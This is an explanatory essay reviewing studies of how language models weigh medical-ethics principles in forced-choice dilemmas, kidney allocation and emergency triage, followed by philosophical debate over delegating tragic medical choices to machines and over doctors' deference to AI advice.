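Researchers infer which considerations count most for a language model by giving it many cases with two options each and making it pick one every time. They have to infer this because a model's trade-offs can't be looked up, unlike the weights a transplant service can publish for a patient's age or distance from the donor.

### Twelve models and 25 doctors

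In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between two recommendations in each of 50 medical dilemmas, a test they call VALUEPRISM. Both recommendations are medically reasonable, but each favors some of the four principles of medical ethics over others. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, perhaps with serious disabilities, and her parents want doctors to continue all treatment. The doctors can put in a new line and keep ventilating her, or take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable.

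OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, starting from published ones. Doctors then reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, some because they depended on medical evidence rather than values, and others because they presented a false dilemma.

In January 2026 the researchers ran each case ten times on 12 models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Qwen 3 Max, Kimi K2, Grok 4, Sonar Pro, GLM 4.6 and Ernie 4.5 VL. Newer models have come out since. They told the models to advise as an experienced physician and to recommend one option even if both were bad. Twenty-five American physicians each answered the same cases once.

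To measure how much the answers varied, the researchers used *entropy*. If a share *p* of the answers favours one option, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy of the answers is 0 when they are all the same and 1 when they split evenly. If nine out of ten answers choose the same option, the entropy is 0.47.

For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy was 0, so each gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

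### Should the same question always get the same answer?

The physicians' median reflects disagreement among 25 people, while the models' median reflects how often a single model repeats its own answer. Nobody asked any doctor the same question ten times, but most doctors would probably repeat their answers too. It is fairer to compare the doctors with the 12 models as a group. Chandak and colleagues did this using the values they had inferred for each doctor and model, and found that two models differed, on average, about as much as two doctors.

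Consistent advice is mostly good for an individual patient. If the woman at 21 weeks asked twice and got opposite advice, she would have good reason to ignore both answers. It would be worse for the model to copy the doctors' disagreement by answering at random in the same proportions. In a case that splits doctors 18 to 7, 28% of women in identical circumstances would get the minority's advice purely by chance.

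A model's consistency becomes a problem when many hospitals use it. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can find another doctor with different priorities. If every hospital in a region bought the same model, patients there would always hear the same side of an 18 to 7 split.

The models' answers also varied no more in the cases that divided the doctors most. The correlation between variation in a model's answers and disagreement among doctors averaged −0.005, or almost zero. So a hospital can't find the contested cases by asking a model ten times and deferring to a doctor whenever the answers differ.

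The models' written replies were more useful than their recommendations alone. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the principles at stake before making a recommendation, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. A system could keep its steady recommendation and add an estimate of how doctors would divide between the options, as the intensive-care system in Amsterdam does.

### Working out values from choices

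The inference uses logistic regression, the same method as the sepsis classifier. For each principle, an option scores +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's scores from the first's gives four differences, Δ₁ to Δ₄. The program then looks for the four weights that best fit the choices in

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + *w*₃Δ₃ + *w*₄Δ₄,

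where *p* is how often the model or doctor picks the first option.

Suppose the woman at 21 weeks wants to wait. Waiting promotes autonomy but violates non-maleficence by exposing her to infection, and ending the pregnancy does the reverse. The differences are +2 for autonomy, −2 for non-maleficence and 0 for the other two. With invented weights of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.3 for non-maleficence, the right-hand side is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so the model would recommend waiting about 73% of the time.

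This scoring counts only harm to the woman. If the fetus is also a patient, ending the pregnancy violates non-maleficence too, and the same choices would lead to different weights. Whoever scores the options must first decide who counts as a patient, as a user of METHAD must.

Finally, the researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%, which widens the differences between them. Weights of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.3 for each of the other principles become shares of 69% and 10%, so a share seven times as large does not mean the principle counts for seven times as much. The table shows the results for the physicians as a group and for four of the models.

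| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' group profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%, while no physician gave it less than 16.7%.

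This test is lenient because the physicians' range is so wide. Their shares for autonomy ran from 16.7% to 81.3%, partly because each physician's profile rests on only 50 answers and is therefore noisy. When the researchers used a method that pulls each profile towards the average, eight models probably fell outside the range instead of four. That method may make the range too narrow, so the true number could be between four and eight. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group, which should concern anyone who thinks the pregnant woman's own decision comes first.

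The scoring of the options is another weak point. Eight doctors scored all the cases again without seeing the original scores, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new scores, six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The ranking of the models by how much they differed from the physicians changed much less. The finding that GPT-5.2 differs from these physicians is therefore more reliable than the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 puts avoiding harm first.

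The physicians were volunteers, mostly from American teaching hospitals, and doctors in Vietnam or Ireland might have produced a different range. A model's profile can also change with an update. In July 2026 the researchers ran the test on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about double GPT-5.2's, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. It was also more consistent, giving at least nine matching answers out of ten in 46 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2.

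### One kidney, two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler cases, in which two patients need the only available kidney. The patients differ in age, alcohol use and number of dependent relatives. The models were older than most of those in VALUEPRISM and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and two DeepSeek models. Each model judged the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times, and the researchers compared the results with people's answers in an earlier study by McElfresh and colleagues.

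Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). This again compares a group of people with single systems. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that a hospital would consult one system repeatedly. Some of the variation among people's choices may also be due to carelessness. In another set of pairs, where one patient was better on every count, agreement among people was typically above 90% but not complete.

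The models differed from people in both their choices and how consistently they made them. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always agreed with the human majority, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. But when the patients differed only in number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, while most people favoured the one with more.

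The researchers also gave the models the eight imaginary patients that Freedman and colleagues had used in their survey for kidney exchanges. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always picked the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always picked the lighter drinker. In each of these models, one consideration always overrode the others. A model that followed such a rule in obstetrics would sacrifice a baby with excellent prospects to spare the woman a tiny risk, or the reverse.

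In transplant cases designed to divide people, most models often chose a different patient than the human majority did. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how many hours the patient could work afterwards, and less weight to time already spent waiting.

### Offering a coin

A forced choice doesn't show whether anyone was torn, so the researchers repeated the 14 pairs with a third answer, "flip a coin". People used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people did.

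The coin-flip wording could itself be the obstacle, because it may seem a frivolous answer to a serious question. The researchers tried other wordings, some based on the explanations McElfresh's team had tested for why people hesitate. The new options were that both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or the respondent needs more information. The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but no version made undecided answers common.

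It is less clear what people mean by choosing the coin, because the data record only the choice and not the reason for it. Some may think the patients have equal claims, others may think the two are on a par, and others may not want to be responsible for a death.

Training can help language models predict people's choices. McElfresh's data include 132 people who each judged 40 pairs of patients. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining ten. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, from 58.0% to 76.7%. When flipping a coin was also an option, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well, with 77.6% and 64.4%.

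Before training, none of the four models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin.

Some of that failure was probably unavoidable, because the models' input described the two patients but not the person choosing. If two people face the same pair and only one is torn, no prediction based on the patients alone can be right for both. A hospital would want a warning that many people find a case hard, which a model could learn to give without predicting which individuals would hesitate.

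### A value, or an effect of the question?

If these tests measured stable values, different tests should give similar results. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 208 cases to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In a typical case, an expensive treatment might help one patient but use up money or a trial place that others need. The models had to answer with a single letter, without explanation.

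When one of the two options served justice, each model chose it between 57% and 70% of the time, a higher rate than for any other principle. Most of those choices favoured sharing resources equally over giving priority to the sickest. In VALUEPRISM, by contrast, justice came first for only three of the 12 models. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it the smallest share of any model, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 chose justice in about 69% of the rare-disease cases where that was an option.

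The two studies used different models and calculated their scores differently, so we would expect some mismatch. But all 11 models in one study leaned the same way, while the 12 models in the other differed from one another, which suggests that the cases matter at least as much as the model. GPT-4.1 wrote the rare-disease cases, and many of them described a committee dividing up something scarce. No panel of doctors answered these cases, so we can't tell whether the preference for justice is unusual.

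Zhao and colleagues also found that the choices depended on who was making the decision. Compared with cases that put a committee in charge, the GPT models' odds of choosing the option that served autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was in charge and 3.7 times as high when a medical team was. The researchers call this an authority bias and worry that models will reinforce whatever power structure a question describes.

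The evidence for a bias is limited because the study did not take one case and change only the decision-maker. The committee cases also had different things at stake. Even if the models do respond to who is deciding, some of that sensitivity would be reasonable, because a committee sharing out a budget ought to think more about fairness than a patient deciding about her own treatment.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the format matters in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They gave models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The models had to reason either before or after deciding, and the people at risk were the same in both versions. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models averaged 0.79 when they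 reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

The models also gave more reasons based on consequences, such as years of life saved, when they explained a decision afterward, and more based on duties and equal treatment when they reasoned beforehand. A doctor who asks a model to justify a recommendation may therefore get reasons that had little to do with how the model arrived at it.

The format can also hide a model's reluctance. When a model refused to answer or used the wrong layout, Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times, until they had a valid choice. In one of their examples, the car could save two homeless people or two executives. The model wrote that "a coin flip approach would be morally preferable", but chose the homeless people because it could not toss a coin. A count of its decisions would record this as a preference for homeless people over executives.

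A language model's priorities may also depend on whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models' priorities shifted between the two formats.

To check for some of these effects, Chandak's team removed the instruction to choose and told ten of the models only that they were physicians advising a patient. About 99% of the answers still recommended one of the two options, so the steadiness did not come from that instruction. But the models still saw exactly two options, which strongly suggested that they should pick one.

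The researchers also reworded the sentences that carried the ethical conflict. Even when they changed nearly all the words in those sentences, the three models they tested departed from their usual choice less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when nothing changed. When the researchers reversed the meaning of a sentence, for example by making a patient want the opposite treatment, the figure rose to 23%. They take this as a sign that the models respond to values rather than phrasing. That is a fair reading, but more than three-quarters of the recommendations stayed the same after a reversal. Some should have stayed the same, because each case contained several considerations and the researchers reversed one at a time.

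Answers that stay the same when a question is reworded are not noise, so a forced-choice test does measure something real. But the result applies only to that model and that type of question. A hospital that wants to know how a model will advise its patients would learn more from testing it on the hospital's own past cases, worded as its doctors would word them, than from a published profile of the model.

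### When there is a third option

Real doctors can go beyond two given options by calling a colleague, repeating a blood test or looking for a bed elsewhere. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a dilemma offers more than two options. They wrote 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face, so most were not medical. They added a compromise and a "reframed" option to the original two. The reframed option changes the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the original question left out.

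Five people and 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each dilemma. The compromise was the most popular choice among people and most of the models, and it often beat both original options. A model's choice between two options is therefore a poor guide to what it would recommend with more freedom. But in the film-based set's dilemmas about safety, people and models seldom chose either of the new options.

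The models' choices also depended heavily on who had written the new options. Models chose a new option 82.0% of the time when GPT-5 had written it and 41.0% when a person had. For people, the rates were 62.2% and 60.4%. Models from other companies showed nearly the same gap as GPT-5, so GPT-5 favouring its own work can't be the whole explanation. The human and GPT-5 options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap was 41 points for models and only two for people, which suggests that models respond to something in machine-written text that has little to do with its merit.

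Choi and colleagues then compared alternatives written by people with those written by three models. Judges usually preferred the models' versions. GPT-5's compromises won 58.0% of their comparisons overall, and people's won 29.3%. The advantage was smaller on feasibility. Among the reframed options, GPT-5's won 43.8% of their feasibility comparisons, and people's won 43.0%.

Feasibility matters more in medicine than in a story. For the woman at 21 weeks, a compromise might be to wait 12 hours with frequent blood tests and end the pregnancy at the first clear sign of infection. That may be good advice, but it is still a decision to wait, and an infection can kill her within a day of being identified. An attractive third option could hide the risk of one of the original two. A model that looks for alternatives is most useful before doctors conclude they face a forced choice.

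### Telling a model how to weigh two mistakes

All these experiments infer a model's priorities from its final choices, which depend on both forecasts and value judgements. A model might advise ending a pregnancy because it overestimates the risk of sepsis or because it gives the fetus little weight. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated forecasts from value judgements in emergency triage, where the question is whether to send a patient to hospital at once.

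Earlier in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department and sent about 10% of the other patients there unnecessarily. Yamin's team started from this result and asked whether such a system fails to recognise emergencies or recognises them but doesn't act.

Their method has three steps:

1. In one conversation, they ask the model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care.
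2. In a separate conversation, they ask it what the patient should do.
3. They compare the answers over many cases and find the probability above which the model usually sends patients to hospital.

That probability implies a ratio between the harms of the two mistakes. If a missed emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the model should send everyone whose probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + *k*). For *k* = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A model that sends patients only above 50% weights the two mistakes equally.

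The researchers tested two models from each of three companies, at three levels of reasoning: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. OpenAI's service had reportedly run on GPT-5-mini. In the main comparison, the models ranked patients by risk very well. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, they would rate the emergency as riskier at least 95% of the time. Most of the difference in their advice therefore came from how much risk they required before sending a patient to emergency care. Without instructions, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94 to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12 to 28% of the other patients unnecessarily.

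The researchers then told the models the ratio in plain words, for example that missing an emergency was ten times as serious as an unnecessary trip. With a ratio of five or ten, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more people on unnecessary trips. The GPT and DeepSeek models generally followed the ratio closely when they could reason first. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not as far as instructed, and the smallest models without reasoning hardly adjusted.

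The real service missed more emergencies than its threshold can explain, so it also misjudged risk or was inconsistent. Each written case came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies in the main comparison probably represent only four original cases. A larger set with a looser definition of emergency gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

Even so, this is the most useful of the experiments for a hospital. Yamin and colleagues show that a model's default ratio varies with its maker and even its reasoning setting, that nobody could have predicted the ratio from outside, and that people can often replace it with their own. Triage is an easier case than most forced choices, because doctors can check later whether a patient needed emergency care, and a single ratio between two mistakes captures most of what is at stake.

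### Has anyone tested mother or baby?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a range of language models would save the mother or the baby. Meier's 2023 commentary examined how one early version of ChatGPT handled such a dilemma, but it was not a systematic test. About a quarter of the rare-disease cases that Zhao's team could sort by type of patient involved a pregnancy. Models favoured somewhat different principles in those cases than in the others, but the researchers did not report whether the models favoured the woman or the fetus.

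The self-driving car study comes closest to a published example. In one dilemma, the car could save "a large woman" or a pregnant woman. The model called the status of the fetus contentious and noted that the stage of pregnancy wasn't given, then chose the pregnant woman, partly because that might save two lives. This is a single answer, so it doesn't show how often the model would make that choice. The dilemma also differs from choosing between mother and baby, because here the fetus is another reason to save the woman.

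A direct test would not be hard to build with the method from the triage study. Researchers could describe the woman at 21 weeks, fix her risk of death at 10% if she waits and 1% if she ends the pregnancy, and raise the baby's chance of survival step by step. A model that gives the two deaths equal weight should start to recommend waiting once the baby's chance passes 9%. If it switched only at 45%, it would be giving her death five times the weight of the baby's. The researchers could then add what the woman wants and see whether the switching point moves. If she has clearly refused to end the pregnancy, a model that follows her decision should recommend waiting whatever the baby's chance of survival.

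## May such a decision be handed to a machine?

A hospital that trusted a model's choices would still have to settle how much of the decision to hand over. Software can take part in a forced choice in four ways:

- **Forecasting:** it estimates what will happen, such as a 20% chance of sepsis, and people decide what to do about it.
- **Advising:** it recommends an option, as METHAD does, and a doctor or patient accepts or rejects the recommendation.
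- **Applying a published rule:** it works out what a rule that people have already adopted requires, as the American lung score does.
- **Deciding:** it picks an option in a case that no rule settles, and staff carry it out.

### Danaher's case for delegation

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues for handing some tragic choices to machines, even if nobody is then responsible for the result. A *responsibility gap*, a problem Andreas Matthias described in 2004, arises when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. People usually hold a machine's makers responsible because they control how it works, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its makers neither chose nor foresaw. Under standard theories, as Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, people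 are responsible only if they had enough control and knowledge. The makers may have had too little of both, and the machine itself cannot be responsible.

Most writers treat these gaps as a problem to solve. Danaher argues that some are welcome:

1. Tragic choices are common. People hold many values that don't reduce to a single scale, and no person can replace another, so helping one leaves a claim unmet.
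2. People cope in three ways. They deny that the choice was tragic, they delegate it to someone else, or they make it themselves and live with the consequences.
3. Each way has a cost. Denial depends on ignoring the truth. Bearing the choice brings guilt and often unfair blame. Delegating to other people moves the distress onto them, as Facebook does when it pays moderators to look at traumatic posts all day.
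4. A machine doesn't suffer, so delegating to it avoids that distress.
5. The benefit is lost if everyone then traces the choice back to a person and blames them. To keep it, people have to accept that nobody is responsible.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which one participant favoured using AI to reduce the emotional burden of deciding.

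Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable and responsive to the trade-offs involved. He warns that people who always delegate hard choices may lose the ability to make them. He also says the argument would fail for a machine that could suffer.

He uses "tragic" broadly enough to include giving to a deworming charity instead of a local homelessness charity. He also thinks it is enough that a choice seems tragic, or that people are unsure whether it is. He therefore doesn't have to prove that moral dilemmas exist, but this weakens the case for delegation, because someone who wrongly believes that both options are equally bad needs better advice more than relief from choosing.

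The fourth step is also less convincing in a hospital than at Facebook. A program that removes violent posts spares the moderator from seeing them. If a program decides that Joan should lose her ventilator to Helen, a nurse still has to disconnect Joan, and a doctor still has to talk to her family. They might find this harder on a machine's instructions than after making a decision they believed in.

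A simpler device, such as a lottery, could also relieve people of the choice. Danaher accepts lotteries when the claims are evenly balanced, but he thinks many choices involve unequal considerations that a person or machine should weigh.

Critics also point out that programming a trade-off forces people to state it, which makes the tragedy harder to ignore. Danaher replies that developers can build systems that don't reveal how they weigh the considerations, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage. This is the weakest part of his case. Britain's liver transplant score was published, so outsiders could enter patients' details and find the fault that pushed liver cancer patients down the list. An opaque system would have spared the planners some discomfort, but it would also have hidden the fault that kept these patients from getting livers.

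### Does the person who delegates stay responsible?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that anyone can get rid of responsibility by delegating. Danaher illustrates the objection with a hospital management team that lets a machine divide its budget among treatments for different illnesses. If the managers had divided the money themselves, they would be responsible for a bad result. Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing to use a machine should change that, even if its manufacturer is responsible too.

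Danaher agrees that managers are responsible for the decision to delegate. He gives three reasons for thinking that they are not fully responsible for what follows:

- **Delegating is a separate act.** Two farmers who disagree about a shared field may be right to call in an arbitrator, however the arbitrator then divides the land.
- **Tragic choices call for restraint in blaming.** If every option was bad, people should hesitate to blame anyone for how the decision was made.
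- **Perhaps nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place.** If so, delegation loses nothing of value.

Farmers can let an arbitrator divide a field because the arbitrator is accountable for the decision. They can ask for an explanation, appeal, or hire someone else next time. If a machine divides the field, nobody has taken on that accountability, so the arbitrator is a poor comparison.

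If it is unfair to blame a doctor for a tragic choice, it is unfair whether or not a machine is available, so the third reason does not by itself justify handing the choice to one. Tessman reached a similar conclusion about blame without handing the choice to anyone. Danaher answers that people blame each other anyway, and that using machines might break the habit. Whether that would help depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon distinguish theories on which people's practices of blaming and resenting make someone responsible from theories on which responsibility depends on facts such as control. If it depends on control, managers who chose the system, set its threshold and could have switched it off would still be responsible even if people stopped blaming them.

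Danaher also considers *agency laundering*, which means hiding one's part in a harm behind a machine. For example, Facebook blamed the complexity of its software when advertisers could target antisemites. He wants people to ask openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it is really tragic. Medicine needs this safeguard. Some nineteenth-century doctors performed craniotomies that a more skilled colleague could have avoided, and a hospital that has cut its intensive care beds may describe the resulting shortage as unavoidable.

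A report for the European Commission separates several gaps that Danaher's argument tends to treat as one. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay compensation. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it. Danaher makes a reasonable case for tolerating a gap in blame, and he suggests that social insurance could compensate the victims. But he gives no good reason to leave a harm unexplained or to have nobody in charge of checking the system. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof praised his article for challenging her assumptions but expected to keep arguing for closing such gaps.

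### The same treatment for the same patient

Another argument for delegation is consistency. Two patients in the same condition should get the same treatment, and when humans decide, they often don't. When doctors split 18 to 7 over a case, a patient's treatment depends on which doctor is on duty.

In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023), Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues argue that AI could make liver allocation more consistent. Suppose a policy gives 70% of the weight to urgency and 30% to expected survival. A committee may drift towards favouring the patients expected to do best without noticing, but a program will apply the weights as written. A system trained on past decisions could also be consistent, and would spare people the awkward job of writing the weights down, but it could repeat the biases in those decisions and make them systematic. Drezga-Kleiminger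 and colleagues say that consistency should be tested, and that nobody should use a system that turns out to be less accurate or consistent than people.

Consistency matters most when patients compete for the same thing, because a lucky decision for one patient then harms another. But consistent decisions can still be wrong. The liver score, for example, consistently treated patients with cancer badly. A machine can also provide consistency without deciding anything that people haven't already settled. The 70% and 30% came from a policy, and the program only did the arithmetic.

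### Markets, politics and juries

Societies had ways of avoiding responsibility for tragic choices long before computers. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how governments ration things that people may die without. They distinguished the decision about how much to provide from the decision about who gets it. A country may choose how many dialysis machines to buy, then treat the shortage as if nobody had chosen it.

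They compared several ways of deciding who gets what:

- **Markets** let people's own spending settle the matter, so no official has to rank anybody. But they openly put a price on life and favour the rich. During the American Civil War, a drafted man could pay $300 to stay at home.
- **Politics** makes officials adopt criteria and defend them. People can vote the officials out, but the criteria announce whose lives the state puts first.
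- **Juries** decide one case at a time and give no reasons. Their members come from the community, so the verdict has some claim to reflect its values, and nobody has to write down that one sort of person matters more than another. Calabresi and Bobbitt called such bodies "aresponsible". The price is that a jury can be arbitrary or prejudiced and nobody can prove it.

They also discussed lotteries. They thought each method eventually offends a value people care about, so societies tend to move from one to the next.

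In the early 1960s, a dialysis centre in Seattle had far more kidney patients than machines. It let an anonymous committee of seven local people choose whom to treat, and they considered such things as income, marriage and churchgoing. When a magazine described their work in 1962, many readers were appalled. Ten years later, the US Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. That ended most of the choices between kidney patients, but it used money that could have treated other people.

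The lung score is a formula that encodes political choices. An opaque model whose choice of patient can't be explained is closer to a jury, which is roughly what Danaher wants. But a jury is tolerable because it is drawn from the community and decides only one case, which limits the harm if it is biased. The model isn't drawn from the community, and it decides every case, so any bias it has affects every patient.

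### Someone who can answer

A patient who may die because of a decision seems to be owed reasons from a person who can answer for it. Answering for a decision involves more than explaining it. A doctor can also change her mind when she learns of a fact she had missed, promise to come back in the morning, or face a complaint. Sarah Meredith wanted something like this when she asked how the liver score worked, but staff told her she wouldn't understand.

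The best reply is that people are not very good at giving reasons either. Doctors can't always say why they chose as they did, and may make up a respectable explanation afterwards. The Seattle committee gave patients no account of its choices. A published formula lets a patient see exactly what counted against her. This reply works well for formulas but much less well for language models, because the reasons a model gives can depend on whether it writes them before or after its choice.

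It also leaves out the second half of the demand, because a formula can show Meredith that her age lowered her score but can't reconsider her case. A hospital can fix this by naming a doctor who understands the system's output, can overrule it and will answer for the result. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, recommend that patients also be able to request an assessment by a human alone. If the system, the doctor and a competent patient disagree, they say, the patient's informed choice should prevail within the range of medically reasonable options. For the woman at 21 weeks, that would mean treating the system's answer as advice.

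### Regret and amends

A machine feels no regret and makes no amends, so it bears no moral residue. Danaher considers this an advantage, but relatives may not. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a concern, raised about military plans for automated triage, that many people want to know that whoever was responsible for a relative's death feels regret or did their best.

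A doctor's regret does not save the patient, and most people would presumably choose an unfeeling system if it gave them better odds of survival. Staff can also comfort a dying patient and support the family without having made the choice. A hospital can apologise for a shortage that no individual on the ward caused.

That answers most of the objection, but discomfort also gives people a reason to change the circumstances. Busey pressed his colleagues to adopt the caesarean because he thought craniotomy was wrong, even when it was the safer operation for the woman. If a program had been choosing between the two and no doctor had felt responsible, fewer people might have looked for a third option. Danaher could reply that relying on guilt to motivate reform puts a heavy burden on doctors, and that a hospital could instead count its unmet claims and publish them. But people could easily overlook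 a number in an annual report.

### When doctors defer too readily

Even if a doctor has the final say, she may defer to the machine. Santangelo and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with a suggestion from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to below 20%, and even very experienced ones got only 45.5% right. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports a July 2026 study in PLOS Digital Health that used invented patients with a fictitious disease. An AI wrongly predicted which patients would respond well to a treatment, and doctors tended to keep trusting it after seeing results that contradicted it.

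These errors concern facts, and people might hold on to their moral views more firmly, though there is less evidence on that. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested how an AI's opinion changes people's moral judgements and then asked participants about the experience. One said that a model which gave its reasoning "led me to think as if it were murder". Others described the AI's decisions as tyrannical and ruthless.

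Doctors already defer to senior colleagues, and deferring to a system that is right more often than they are will usually help the patient. With mammograms, a hospital can check whether deferring helps, because a biopsy will eventually show who was right. In a forced choice, the hospital often can't check, because nobody sees how the other option would have turned out, so bad advice can go unnoticed for years.

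The risk of blame gives doctors another reason to defer to the system. If a patient dies after an obstetrician overrides it, she has to explain why, whereas if she followed it, she can cite its recommendation. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human user of an automated system who takes the blame for something they barely controlled.

Santangelo and colleagues argue that human control is meaningful only if the user has enough competence, time, information and authority, and a workable alternative. Hospitals can do something about each of these, for example by asking doctors to record their own view before they see the system's, and by staffing the ward so that someone has time to disagree. But an obstetrician who is operating at night when the system hands back a case has no time to overrule it, despite having the authority to do so.

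### One model in many hospitals

If most hospitals buy the same model, patients can no longer turn to a doctor with different priorities, and a single update can change the advice at all of them overnight.

But patients in an emergency rarely choose their doctor, so when doctors differ, the treatment a woman gets for a fever at two in the morning depends on luck. Countries also impose one set of values on purpose when they pass an abortion law or adopt a score for ranking liver transplant patients, and few people think every hospital should have its own. Hospitals also don't have to accept a model's defaults, since some models will follow an instruction about how to weigh one mistake against another.

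Two worries remain after these replies. The first is about who chose the values. Voters can remove a legislature, and patients can lobby a transplant service, but the way a commercial model balances values may be a by-product of training that nobody chose.

Relying on a machine could also keep doctors from learning which operation is better. Doctors found out that the caesarean had improved because some of them performed it while most did not, which allowed Busey to compare results from Dresden with results elsewhere. A model trained on British practice in 1870 would have recommended craniotomy almost every time. If every hospital had followed it, there would have been no caesareans to compare, and the model would have looked better and better as its advice became the only practice on record.

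### What people accept

Bigman and Gray put this question to people in a series of experiments, published in 2018 as *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. In the medical experiments, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants read that either a doctor or a computer had decided to operate, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for the doctor or computer to make that decision.

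| | Doctor decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the doctor even when the computer made the same decision and it turned out well. This seemed to be partly because they thought computers can't fully think or feel. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions made no significant difference.

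The computer's role mattered much more. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide, four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. Success rates also mattered if people could compare them. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer over the doctor. The share was 72% when the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. But people who judged only one decision-maker rated a computer with a 95% success rate no better than one with a 75% rate.

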